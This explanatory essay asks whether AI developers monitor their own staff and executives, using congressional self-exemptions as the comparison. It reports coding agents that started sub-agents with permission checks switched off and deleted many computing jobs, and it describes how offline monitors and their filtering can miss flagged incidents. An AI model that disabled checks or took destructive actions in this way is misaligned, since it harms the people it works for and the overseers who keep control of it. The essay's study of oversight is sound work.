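# Do AI developers subject their own staff and leadership to the monitoring they build?

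## What AI developers monitor, and four tests of whether insiders are covered

Companies that build advanced AI models screen customers' requests for signs of weapons work, hacking or fraud, guard the files that make up each model, and keep records of what their AI systems do. They also employ people with far more access than any customer, from contractors who grade a model's answers to executives who decide who may use it. A company that monitors its customers may not monitor these people, or may monitor its junior engineers but not its chief executive.

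A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the *model weights*. Customers of a closed model don't have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers, which run the model behind the developer's filters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without those filters. *Leadership* means the chief executive, other executives, founders and board members. *Staff and contractors* means everyone else who works for the developer, including people employed by outside vendors.

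### Use inside the company

*Internal use* is a company's use of a model it built, often before public release and sometimes instead of it. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an early report on the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). According to the report, the internal version may have weaker safeguards than the public one, and may have permission to access company resources, change code and execute commands. The company also uses it for its own research, including research on the next model.

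AI developers normally release a model after their staff have started using it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, says that staff had the model before the public did, as with the company's other frontier models. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, puts the usual gap at months. But some models now remain internal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff use "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation and which it has no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was only somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, which selected outside partners could use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that Model 2 had also not gone through the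 full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and the size of the gap is their judgement. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

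If the strongest models do stay inside the company, only insiders have authorised access to them, and a filter on the public service does not restrain those insiders. Apollo Research adds that a company can give access to all staff or only to select teams or executives. When fewer people have access, there are fewer colleagues to notice misuse. Apollo's worst case is a small group using the models to seize political power.

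### Three controls

*Insider-threat security* deals with the risk that someone with authorised access steals, sabotages or misuses what they can reach. Anthropic (2023) lists an insider-threat programme, central security logs, alerts on access to weights, and fake weights as bait on the page that tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's published rules for managing severe risks from its models). The list dates from October 2024, when parts of it were still plans. In daily work, a researcher who needs the weights for an afternoon's experiment confirms the request with a hardware key, writes down a reason and waits for a colleague to approve it. The colleague's approval is required under *two-party authorisation*, a rule that a second person must approve a sensitive action.

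*Logging of model use* produces an *access log*, a record of who used which model or file, when, and with what permissions. Developers often store the text of the session too. A log alone stops nothing, so developers add *offline monitoring*, the review of recorded model use after the event. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a process in which one model scans the sessions, further automated steps discard common false alarms and summarise the rest, and researchers read a small number by hand. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision) to clear out old test files. The log records the instruction, the commands the agent ran and the account used. If the agent also deleted a colleague's files, a reviewer may spot it the next day.

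*Misuse safeguards* are the filters, account checks and investigations that stop users getting dangerous help from a model. Anthropic planned them in layers: access rules for different types of user, classifiers that score requests and answers in real time, slower analysis afterwards, and a search for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round the filters. If a customer asks how to make a bacterium more lethal, the answer may stop partway. If the attempts continue, investigators can examine the account's history and close the account. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of actors who had abused its models since December 2025. The company said it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, the Florida radio station WDBO reported. *Safeguards-off access* is permission to use a model with some or all of these safeguards disabled.

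Security professionals have used the word "insider" in two ways. Until 2023, Britain's technical authority for personnel security reserved it for people who exploit their legitimate access, or intend to. Its newer definition covers anyone with past or present authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, observe that this makes literally everyone an insider, and they prefer the narrower sense. The wider sense works better for a question about coverage, because it includes both the founder and the temp, whether or not they are under suspicion. Martin and Mercer also explain that insiders can do more harm than outsiders because colleagues trust them, they have legitimate access, they understand the security regime, and they may have authority over others. That last advantage grows with rank.

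### Monitoring the agent and monitoring the person

Much of what developers publish about internal monitoring concerns the AI agent and says little about the person directing it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers only harm that comes largely from a model's own actions and excludes cases where intentional harm by humans plays a central role. Its appendix describes separate systems for different threats. Offline monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks for misbehaviour by the model. Security monitoring of servers and employees' devices is meant to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. Automated screening checks for specific misuse such as bioweapons work.

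The same log can be used to monitor both the agent and the employee, since it records the employee's instructions as well as the agent's actions. What reviewers find depends on whose conduct they are checking. Suppose an employee tells an agent to copy a rival team's confidential results into a private folder, and the agent does so. A reviewer checking whether the agent followed instructions would find nothing wrong, but one checking the employee's conduct would flag the instruction.

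Whether a reviewer learns of an employee's misconduct also depends on what the monitor reads and which cases are filtered out afterwards. Anthropic's April update describes one monitor that reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, and another that also reads the prompt. A reviewer who has only the output sees only the parts of an employee's request that the model repeats. Later filtering can also remove cases that the monitor flagged. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the later stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of AI behaviour. An employee's misconduct could be filtered out in the same way unless someone had set the filter to keep it.

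Proposals from outside the companies have a similar emphasis. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* asks developers to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for patterns such as scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own goals), and follow up. A developer that did this would have most of the records it needed to check on people too. Evidence that a developer monitors its agents is therefore evidence that a log exists, but it does not show that anyone uses the log to examine what employees do.

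### Three controls by three groups

Setting the controls against the groups gives a grid of nine cells. Each cell below shows what monitoring would have to reach.

| | Customers | Staff and contractors | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat security | Little to cover: customers of closed models never hold the weights | Requests for weights and secrets, work devices, file transfers | The same, plus the power to approve other people's requests or waive the rules |
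| Logging of model use | Prompts and answers on the public service | Sessions with released and unreleased models, including agents left to run alone | The same, plus sessions that assistants run on an executive's behalf |
| Misuse safeguards | Filters, account checks, bans | The same filters, or recorded safeguards-off access | The same, plus decisions about who gets safeguards-off access |

The customer column is an uneven baseline because some customers have zero-retention arrangements, under which the developer does not keep their traffic. "Staff are logged like customers" could therefore describe strict or loose monitoring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that Anthropic wants to move to 30-day retention on its most capable models, partly because an attack spread over many requests can look harmless when each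 request is viewed alone.

*Self-exemption* means that the people who make a rule leave themselves out of it, either explicitly or by not mentioning themselves. In the grid, it would appear as a control that applies to customers and staff but has no counterpart for leadership.

### The four tests

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* defines monitoring as logging, analysis and enforcement. These correspond to tests of coverage, review and consequence. A fourth test, of control, is needed because anyone with power over the log can undo the rest.

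Coverage is whether the company records the group's activity. Missing records can hide wrongdoing or leave an innocent explanation unproven. ai.rud.is recounts an example from Anthropic's August report. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many of the computing jobs on the cluster. Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of that damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

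Review is the test of whether anyone reads the record. No company can have people read every session, so in practice the test is whether reviewers sample each group's sessions at comparable rates and whether the same instructions for flagging sessions apply to every group. If executives' sessions are logged but reviewers can't open the log without the executives' consent, the log passes the coverage test but fails the review test.

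The test of consequence is whether a finding leads to the same result whoever it concerns. Customers can lose their accounts. For internal incidents, the responses in Anthropic's April update are to reverse the damage, look for similar actions, patch security or monitoring, change training and research the cause. These are all repairs to systems, and none deals with the person who gave the instruction. That makes sense in a document about misbehaving models, but it doesn't show whether staff face consequences. Settling that would take a personnel policy or, better, a record of past cases showing whether a prompt that would close a customer's account starts an inquiry when a vice-president types it.

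The test of control is who can switch the monitoring off or delete the record. The *log custodian* is the person or body that holds the records and decides who may read, alter or delete them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use disabled the bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The flag also disabled the record of what the filters would have caught. Raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. If the flag had stopped those too, nobody could have reconstructed what happened. This was an accident, but someone with authority over such a setting could create the same gap on purpose.

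A group can pass the tests of coverage, review and consequence but fail the test of control, as when executives' sessions are all logged but the executives are allowed to erase the log. *Symmetric monitoring* passes all four tests for leadership, staff and customers. A company that monitors nobody treats everyone alike but doesn't meet this definition, because it passes none of the tests.

### Equal treatment and identical treatment

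Equal treatment does not require the same filter for everyone. For example, a biosecurity researcher at a frontier developer may have the job of finding out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. She has to ask the model questions that would get a customer banned, and she has to ask them with the filters off, because otherwise she would be testing the filters instead of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the same reason for reducing safeguards for outside evaluators of hacking ability.

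Customers can get exceptions as well. Anthropic says in a report on its safeguards that it lets some users work without the filters after staff manually check the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. Anthropic calls this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a safeguard that takes the place of another. Equal treatment means that an employee gets an exception on the same terms, and that the four tests still apply to her. She states a purpose, someone else approves it, the permission covers a named model for a fixed period, and a reviewer reads the logs of her sessions.

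A job title is not a substitute for that process. When Anthropic searched the contractor-platform transcripts for harmful biology, its search model rated 1,197 of them high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A tester's questions look much like an attacker's. The Next Web also cites a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, a hostile actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An exemption granted for the role alone, with no record of how people use it, would have covered that person too.

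Some employees' work has to be monitored differently. According to the *Sabotage Risk Report*, a fairly small minority of employees opted out of the monitor on Claude Code, some because they handled user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide. That is a good reason to use another form of review, such as a restricted log under a separate custodian, but not to go without review. Requests like the biosecurity researcher's are harder to handle when the applicant is more senior. Her request goes to someone who can refuse it, but a chief executive who wants the same access may be asking a subordinate.

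## How lawmakers exempted themselves from their own rules

Legislatures faced this problem long before AI companies did. Nobody ranks above a parliament, so its members decide whether the rules they write apply to them. Their choices are easier to study than a company's because statutes, debates and court rulings are public. Lawmakers' exemptions from surveillance are the closest parallel to the question about AI developers, but their older exemptions from American workplace law show more clearly how lawmakers create an exemption and what it can hide.

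### Leaving the legislature out of the statute

For decades the US Congress exempted itself from employment laws it wrote for the rest of the country. An early example in *Should Congress Be Above the Law?* (Greenberg, 1993) is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs bargaining between employers and unions. Greenberg wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wanted the exemptions ended. But Congress's own workplace-rights office, the Office of Compliance, also wrote that Congress had spent more than half a century "consistently excluding itself" from laws on workplace safety, civil rights and employment.

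The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 excluded Congress along with other public employers. Later exclusions are harder to explain as part of a general exemption for government. A separate statute gave unions in federal agencies bargaining rights, and the Freedom of Information Act opened agency records to the public, but neither law covered Congress.

Until a 1995 reform, congressional staff lacked most of the federal protections that other workers had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026). A bill that the House took up on 4 January 1995, printed in the Congressional Record's *Congressional Accountability Act of 1995* (1995), listed ten laws to apply to the legislative branch. They included the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the job-discrimination title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964,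 the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Some of the ten already applied in part to some congressional staff.

Greenberg explains that lawmakers usually exempted Congress by leaving it off the list of bodies a law covered, or by defining a term to exclude it. Few of these laws had a clause exempting Congress. The 1970 safety law applied to all employers, but its definition of "employer" excluded the United States, and therefore Congress. Anyone checking a company's monitoring policy should therefore read the definitions first. A policy that covers "users" and "employees" may not apply to a founder who sits on the board and draws no salary.

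Congress's exemption from workplace safety law spared it inspections as well as fines. In 1992 Representative John Boehner invited safety inspectors into his own office, and they found hazards, such as ragged carpet edges, that would have cost a private employer $1,500 in fines. A wider audit, which Boehner and other members requested, found 140 violations in congressional offices. The fines would have come to nearly $1 million if the law had applied.

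### Internal rules in place of outside enforcement

Congress adopted some rules for itself. In 1988 the House passed a resolution that banned discrimination against its employees and set up an Office of Fair Employment Practices to hear complaints. The two senior members of the committee that ran House administration appointed the office's staff and could dismiss them at will. Members of Congress and congressional staff sat on the panels that heard cases and appeals. House employees who lost had no right to go to court. Senate employees could appeal to a court after the internal stages. But Senate leaders chose the director of the Senate's office, set the director's pay and could dismiss the director at will.

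In its first four years, the House office received over 1,200 contacts. Sixteen became formal cases, four went through the whole process, and one ended in the employee's favour. None of the sixteen concerned sexual harassment. Someone who saw only these figures would think the House was a good employer.

A *Washington Post* survey of women on congressional staff in February 1993 suggests otherwise. Greenberg reports that they experienced harassment at rates comparable to the private sector. Of those polled, 93 percent would have been reluctant to file a claim against a member, 83 percent feared dismissal if they reported harassment, and 61 percent thought the existing procedures were ineffective. Greenberg was arguing for reform, and reluctance in a survey doesn't prove that any particular woman withheld a complaint. But in a survey by a joint committee of Congress that year, most of the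 staff who responded said fear of harming their careers would make them unlikely to complain.

The House rules covered members, at least for discrimination, but members also controlled the office that received complaints against them. A security team that reports to the chief executive is in a similar position when the chief executive's own account triggers an alert. Under that arrangement, a low number of recorded incidents among executives would be weak evidence of good conduct.

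### Access that comes with the office

A security clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. Members of Congress, the president, the vice president and Supreme Court justices don't need one. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that the Constitution fixes the qualifications for these posts, so requiring a clearance would take a constitutional amendment. The people who hold these posts are also traditionally treated as trustworthy.

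Lawmakers' staff generally need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement to see classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (updated May 2026). A House member may have at most two cleared staff. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* criticizes these restrictions because members can read material that their advisers often can't help them with.

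House members and staff also face different consequences after a leak. An employee who breaks the security rules can lose both clearance and job, but members don't hold clearances. They remain eligible for access to classified information as long as they hold their seats, the secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood told Roll Call (2021). The heaviest penalty the House can impose on a member is expulsion, which requires a two-thirds vote.

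Lawmakers are exempt from vetting but not from other controls. The House intelligence committee can refuse its documents to members who don't sit on it, or offer them only a briefing. House members have sworn a secrecy oath since 1995, although senators have no equivalent. When the Senate intelligence committee passes classified material to a senator outside the committee, its security director must record what went to whom, even though no one has vetted the senator. A company could likewise keep a log for founders whose access to model weights comes with their position.

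### Exemption from surveillance

Britain has the longest-running example. In November 1966, when some MPs feared that the security services were tapping their telephones, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the House of Commons, in answer to parliamentary questions, that MPs' phones would not be tapped. *The 'Wilson Doctrine'* (Pilbeam and Strickland, 2014) traces the doctrine to that statement. Tony Blair kept it in 2006 after considering advice from the commissioner who reviewed interception, and Gordon Brown reaffirmed it the next year. In the House of Commons' *Wilson Doctrine Debate* (2015), one speaker recounted this history to show that successive governments had presented the protection as absolute.

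For almost fifty years MPs had relied on the Wilson Doctrine, a promise that ministers made, interpreted and could withdraw. A few days before the debate, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, ruled that MPs' communications with constituents had the same statutory protection as everyone else's. The ruling surprised many MPs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *IPT rules on interception of Parliamentarians' communications* (2015). ITPro's *GCHQ is allowed to track MP communications* quotes the tribunal's finding that the doctrine "has no legal effect", although the agencies still had to follow their own guidance.

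Parliament then turned the promise into a legal procedure. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister who wants a warrant to intercept a legislator's communications must also get the prime minister's approval. A parallel section covers hacking into legislators' devices. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the prime minister name up to five senior ministers who can approve an urgent interception if the prime minister is incapacitated or without access to secure communications. These rules were in force in August 2026. The same interception power therefore applies to British legislators, with an extra approval, and they are no longer exempt even by convention.

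In the European Union, the dispute concerns a proposed regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original 2022 proposal included scanning private messages, even encrypted ones. According to a summary, the draft that the Council of the EU (2025) was negotiating in October 2025 excludes accounts that the state uses for national security, law and order or military purposes. Because the exemption depends on an account's purpose, it would apply to a police officer's work account but not to a politician's account as such. The popular charge that politicians had exempted themselves therefore overstates the text, though the exemption's scope would depend heavily on who decided which accounts qualified.

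The October text was a negotiating draft and never became law. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the regulation, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). An interim law allows providers to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the European Parliament wants a permanent law to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's permission, but the Council and Commission disagree. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but important points are still open, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). Parliament's version would give every user the protection that officials might otherwise seek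 for themselves.

In 2023, investigators working for the special counsel Jack Smith obtained phone records of several Republican U.S. senators while examining Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Such records list the numbers a phone called and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. After the senators found out, the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, added a provision to the bill that ended the 2025 government shutdown, PBS reported. It became law on 12 November 2025 as part of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025). The provision let senators sue the government for $500,000 each time it took their data without notifying them. It applied retroactively to 2022 and did not cover members of the House, as the news site NOTUS noted.

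The House debated repeal a week later, according to the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process* (2025). Morelle, a New York Democrat, objected that the law "applies only to them". Roy, a Texas Republican, thought the investigators had abused their power but wanted any remedy to cover all Americans. The House voted unanimously for repeal, while Senate Republicans defended the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Clash Over Law That Could Net Senators Millions* (2025). Congress repealed the law on 3 February 2026.

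An older protection for senators remains in the U.S. Code's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms*. Since 2020, no court order can stop a provider from telling a Senate office that someone has demanded its data. If the office or its provider objects promptly, a court must block or narrow the demand. Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn relied partly on the notification rule when she sued Smith over her phone records in September 2026. She also made constitutional claims. She asked for $1 in damages, according to Walker's *Jack Smith faces new lawsuit over congressional phone records* (2026). Smith has told the Senate that he complied with the law.

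### What the justifications support

Lawmakers have defended these exemptions with serious arguments. Most of these arguments show only that someone else should enforce the rules, not that the rules should not apply to lawmakers at all.

One argument for exempting Congress rests on the separation of powers. If agencies under the president could inspect and fine Congress, a president could send inspectors to harass opponents. Greenberg accepts this concern but notes that tax and criminal law already bind members, and a president could abuse those more easily. Congress also has a procedure for such conflicts. A congressional employee who receives a subpoena submits it to the House or Senate, which usually tells the employee to comply but can fight the subpoena in court if it raises a constitutional problem. The danger of political enforcement is therefore a reason for a right to object before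 an independent judge, but it gives little support to the in-house offices of 1993, which left Congress to write the rules, enforce them and judge the cases.

Legislative independence supports a limited exemption. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields members from lawsuits and prosecutions, but only over legislative acts such as speeches and votes. In the 1980s a federal appeals court let the manager of a House restaurant pursue a sex discrimination claim but barred a race discrimination claim by a clerk who transcribed testimony, because the clerk's work was too close to lawmaking. Recent rulings have kept the protection narrow. In 2023 an appeals court allowed a limited search of Representative Scott Perry's phone, and in August 2026 another refused to dismiss charges against Representative LaMonica McIver over a confrontation with federal agents, Roll Call reports.

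Lawmakers' need for protection from a hostile executive applies most directly to surveillance. Blackburn alleges in her complaint that Smith's team got a judge to order the phone company to stay silent without telling the judge that the records belonged to a senator. Smith says secrecy was necessary because Trump had a history of threatening witnesses. If Blackburn is right, the remedy is to make sure the judge knows whose records the government wants, and perhaps to notify the senator later, neither of which requires immunity. Britain's requirement for the prime minister's signature is a weaker safeguard because the prime minister leads the executive. It can protect an opposition MP from an overreaching minister but not from a hostile prime minister.

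Confidentiality matters to constituents as well as to lawmakers. People write to their representatives about agencies that might be listening, and even a list of phone numbers can expose a whistleblower. This is a good reason to restrict who reads a lawmaker's records, or to have an independent reviewer remove constituents' messages before investigators see the rest. It does not justify hiding the lawmaker's own dealings, such as those with a lobbyist offering a bribe.

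The constitutional argument about clearances supports exempting members from vetting, because an agency that could deny a clearance to an elected member could partly overrule the voters. But logging what the member reads gives the agency no such veto. Some members also said privately that obeying their own workplace laws would cost Congress too much, which, if true, was a reason to reconsider the laws for everyone.

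### Madison's answer

In *Federalist* No. 57, one of the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution, James Madison wrote that any law representatives made would have its "full operation on themselves and their friends". He considered this one of the strongest bonds between rulers and the people, and thought that without it any government would degenerate into tyranny. Greenberg adds the practical benefit that lawmakers who must obey a rule find out what burdens it imposes and where it is badly written.

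Madison's principle allows a different enforcer for lawmakers, as long as the law still has its full operation on them. An independent court could meet that condition, but an office whose staff the members can dismiss could not, whatever its written rules. Legislative acts and security clearances are harder cases because lawmakers do escape a rule that binds others. Those exceptions are defensible because they protect the voters' choice of representative and the work they elected that person to do, but they don't protect everything a member does.

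### Where the comparison with a company fails

Voters can remove a lawmaker who abuses an exemption. Madison relied above all on public vigilance to stop representatives from favouring themselves. The public cannot vote out the chief executive of an AI company, and customers who object can only leave. Directors or controlling shareholders may be able to dismiss the chief executive, but sometimes the chief executive is the controlling shareholder.

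On the other hand, a company's owners may exempt themselves from its rules in a way that lawmakers may not. Citizens have to obey the law, while employees and customers agree to a company's terms. An owner who enters the company's vault without signing the visitors' book does not violate equal citizenship, and Madison's charge of tyranny would not apply. The case for that freedom is strongest when only the owners stand to lose. If an executive misused a frontier model to plan a cyberattack, most of the victims would own no shares and would never have agreed to the company's terms.

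The lawmakers' justifications are also weaker in a company. A chief executive has no constitutional office and faces no rival branch of government, and the security team that might investigate works for the chief executive. The argument from independence fits a board member better. A director investigating the chief executive has good reason to keep management's security staff from reading her messages. She still needs monitoring if she can access the model weights or use unreleased models, but someone outside management should hold those records.

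## Reforms that ended exemptions, and what made them hold

In January 1995 Congress ended most of its exemptions from workplace law, and the reform is still in force. In 2012 it passed a law on members' share trading, but removed some of the law's disclosure rules within about a year. In Britain, MPs tried to exempt themselves from a disclosure law in 2007, and two years later they lost control of their own expenses.

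A reform has held if, years later, the rule still binds the people at the top and they have not weakened whoever enforces it. By that standard, a reform can hold even if misconduct continues.

### The Congressional Accountability Act

Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa pushed for the Act for years. Opponents argued in public that the Constitution barred outside regulation of Congress, but Grassley thought they mostly wanted to avoid the inconvenience. According to Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make*, the bill never got a clean floor vote until Republicans put it first in the Contract with America, their manifesto for the 1994 elections. Republicans won both chambers, and the Act passed 98 to 1 in the Senate and 390 to 0 in the House.

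The Act as passed, Public Law 104-1, applies eleven laws to the legislative branch. Four deal with discrimination. The others cover minimum wages and overtime, family leave, workplace safety, union rights, lie-detector tests, notice of mass layoffs and veterans' jobs. Earlier statutes had used their definitions to leave Congress out, but the Act's definition of an "employing office" begins with the personal office of each representative and senator.

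The Act also created the Office of Compliance, now the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights. The party leaders of both chambers jointly appoint its five-member board, but they can remove a member only for listed causes such as neglect of duty. Under the in-house systems of 1988, congressional leaders could fire complaint handlers at will.

Suppose a legislative assistant believes her senator's office refused her a promotion because of her age. She has 180 days to file a claim with the office. A hearing officer does a preliminary review and reports to her and her employer. If the claim is viable, she can ask for a confidential hearing before another officer, who decides the case and can award damages. That officer can let both sides gather evidence first. Either side can appeal to the board and then to a federal appeals court. She can also skip the hearing and sue in a federal district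 court, normally within 70 days of filing her claim, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The office can enforce safety rules without waiting for an employee to file a claim. Its inspectors found that staff chained the Capitol's outside doors at night, which could have trapped the cleaners in a fire. In 1998 they issued citations over badly stored flammable liquids. But Kevin Mulshine, who helped an employee file the first claim on the day the office opened, left after about two years because he found it too passive. He told Roll Call that colleagues waited for someone to walk in. Grassley thinks the office has done its job properly. Employees filed 59 claims across the legislative branch in 2023, only two of them against House members' offices. Such a low count can't show which man is right, just as the few complaints under the old House system couldn't show whether that system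 worked.

### What stayed exempt

The Act requires the board to report every two years on which federal employment and public-access laws still don't apply to Congress, and whether they should. Congressional committees that send an employment bill to the floor must also explain how it applies to the legislative branch or why it doesn't. Any member can object if the explanation is missing, but a majority can waive the requirement.

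While Congress was debating the 2012 share-trading law, Fox News published a list of the exemptions Congress still had. The list included exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, from subpoenas in safety investigations, and from requirements to protect whistleblowers and keep records of workplace injuries. Congress also did not have to post notices of workers' rights or train staff about them.

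The Congressional Research Service's brief of May 2026 can confirm little of this list because it covers only discrimination law, where it finds that congressional staff generally have the same substantive rights as other workers. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Recommendations for Improvements to the Congressional Accountability Act* (2024), the board's own report, is a better check. Congress closed the gaps on notices and training in 2018. In December 2024, it still lacked whistleblower protection, injury records, and any duty to keep the personnel records that other employers must keep. The Freedom of Information Act still covers only executive agencies. The board's report lists safety subpoenas neither among its current requests nor among those Congress has granted, so it doesn't show whether that gap remains.

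After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the office's general counsel asked the Capitol Police what injuries officers had suffered and how. The police had no duty to keep injury records, and without them their answer was too vague to show how each officer had been hurt. That limited the safety measures the office could prescribe.

New exemptions can also appear by accident. In 2022 Congress gave nursing mothers stronger rights to break time and a private room. The drafters removed the old provision, which covered congressional staff, and put the new one in a section of the law that the 1995 Act doesn't apply to Congress. As a result, congressional staff lost their old protection and didn't get the new one. The board reported the gap in its next review, and members introduced bills to fix it, but none had passed by the end of 2024.

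The board can only recommend changes. It first asked for whistleblower protection in 1998 and was still asking 26 years later. A bill to adopt many of its early proposals died without a committee hearing or a vote, and the Office of Compliance warned that neglect might gradually erode the Act. Congress must also approve most of the office's detailed regulations. In 2022 the House accepted new rules that let an office exempt a job from overtime only if it pays at least $684 a week. The Senate had not acted by December 2024, so its offices still used thresholds from 1996, which were as low as $155 a week. In February, the office's executive director invited staff and the public to suggest items for its next list of recommendations (Crane, 2026).

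### Who pays after the 2018 amendments

Until 2018, a Treasury account paid awards and settlements even for claims that a member had personally harassed someone. Employees also had to go through counselling and mediation before taking a claim further. These arrangements became hard to defend during the #MeToo movement, when many women publicly accused powerful men of harassment. Congress amended the Act in December 2018.

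The Treasury still pays the claimant first, so she doesn't have to wait for the member's money. But the member must repay the Treasury if the payment resolves a claim that the member personally committed harassment or retaliated against someone for reporting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 Reform Act*. Members who leave Congress still owe the debt, as Shoot (2018) noted in *Congress Passes Bipartisan Bill Making Lawmakers Personally Liable* when the bill passed. The office must also refer resolved harassment claims against members and senior staff to the ethics committees, and publish each year which offices' claims led to payments.

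Other kinds of discrimination fall outside the repayment rule. If the assistant in the earlier example won her age claim, the senator would owe nothing under the statute, even if he had personally refused the promotion. A pending bill, H.R. 8126, would make members repay for any discrimination they personally committed. The House has partly closed this gap through its current rules, which bar its administration committee from settling a claim that a member personally discriminated unless the member agrees to repay.

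In its *Annual Report on Awards and Settlements* for 2025, the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights lists only one House payment, $98,650 for a discrimination claim involving the former office of Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who was by then labor secretary. Roll Call's *Government paid discrimination claim related to office of ex-Rep. Chavez-DeRemer* (2026) explains that the Treasury paid the claim against her office because there was no finding that she had personally discriminated. The public could still see the office's name and the amount.

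Older cases are much harder to trace. In June 2026 the House demanded the names of members behind past harassment payments. The office named seven, with settlements totaling more than $550,000, including estimates for benefits such as paid leave. It could not give a complete answer because it had destroyed 32 case records from 1996 to 2005 under an earlier retention policy, according to Roll Call's *Taxpayers spent more than $500,000 on House sexual harassment payouts* (2026). Even if nobody intended a cover-up, the independent office's ten-year deletion rule had removed evidence that the House later wanted.

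The amendments have not ended the fear of reporting either. Two members resigned in 2026 over sexual misconduct allegations, and the House censured a third for his conduct towards two young aides. Representative Kat Cammack, who co-leads a task force on the problem, said former staff came forward only now because they had expected a complaint to end their careers. *Sexual harassment rules for Congress are under review* (ABC News, 2026) reported that she also criticised the 180-day limit. *Congress grapples with sexual misconduct* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that the task force hopes to publish its proposals this month.

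### The STOCK Act

In November 2011 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that members of Congress were trading shares in companies their work affected. Within five months Congress had passed the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act, or STOCK Act. It states that members are not exempt from the ban on insider trading (trading on important information that the public doesn't have). It also requires them to report share trades of more than $1,000, including those of spouses and dependent children, within 30 days of learning of the trade and never more than 45 days after it.

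The original Act would have put these reports in a searchable online database and published the financial disclosures of thousands of senior officials and congressional staff. In April 2013, after the National Academy of Public Administration warned in a study of risks to officials' security, Congress dropped online publication for most of them. The security argument had some force for officials with sensitive jobs and no public profile. But Congress also dropped the requirement for a searchable database of members' own reports, which were going to stay public anyway, so anyone looking for patterns would have to collect them one by one.

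The usual penalty for a late report is $200, and the ethics committees, whose members are legislators, can waive it. Business Insider counted 78 members of the 2021–22 Congress who had broken the reporting rules. Insider trading carries prison terms and large fines under securities law, but prosecutors have to prove what a member knew and that the information wasn't public. They investigated several senators who sold shares early in the Covid-19 pandemic and closed those cases without charges.

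The evidence on whether members of Congress profit from their position has changed over time. Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004), in *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, built a hypothetical portfolio of the shares that senators bought between 1993 and 1998. It beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month. In a later study of the House, covering 1985 to 2001, they found an advantage of 0.55 points a month. Eggers and Hainmueller (2013), in *Capitol Losses*, reconstructed what members actually held from 2004 to 2008 and found that the average member's investments trailed the market by two to three percentage points a year.

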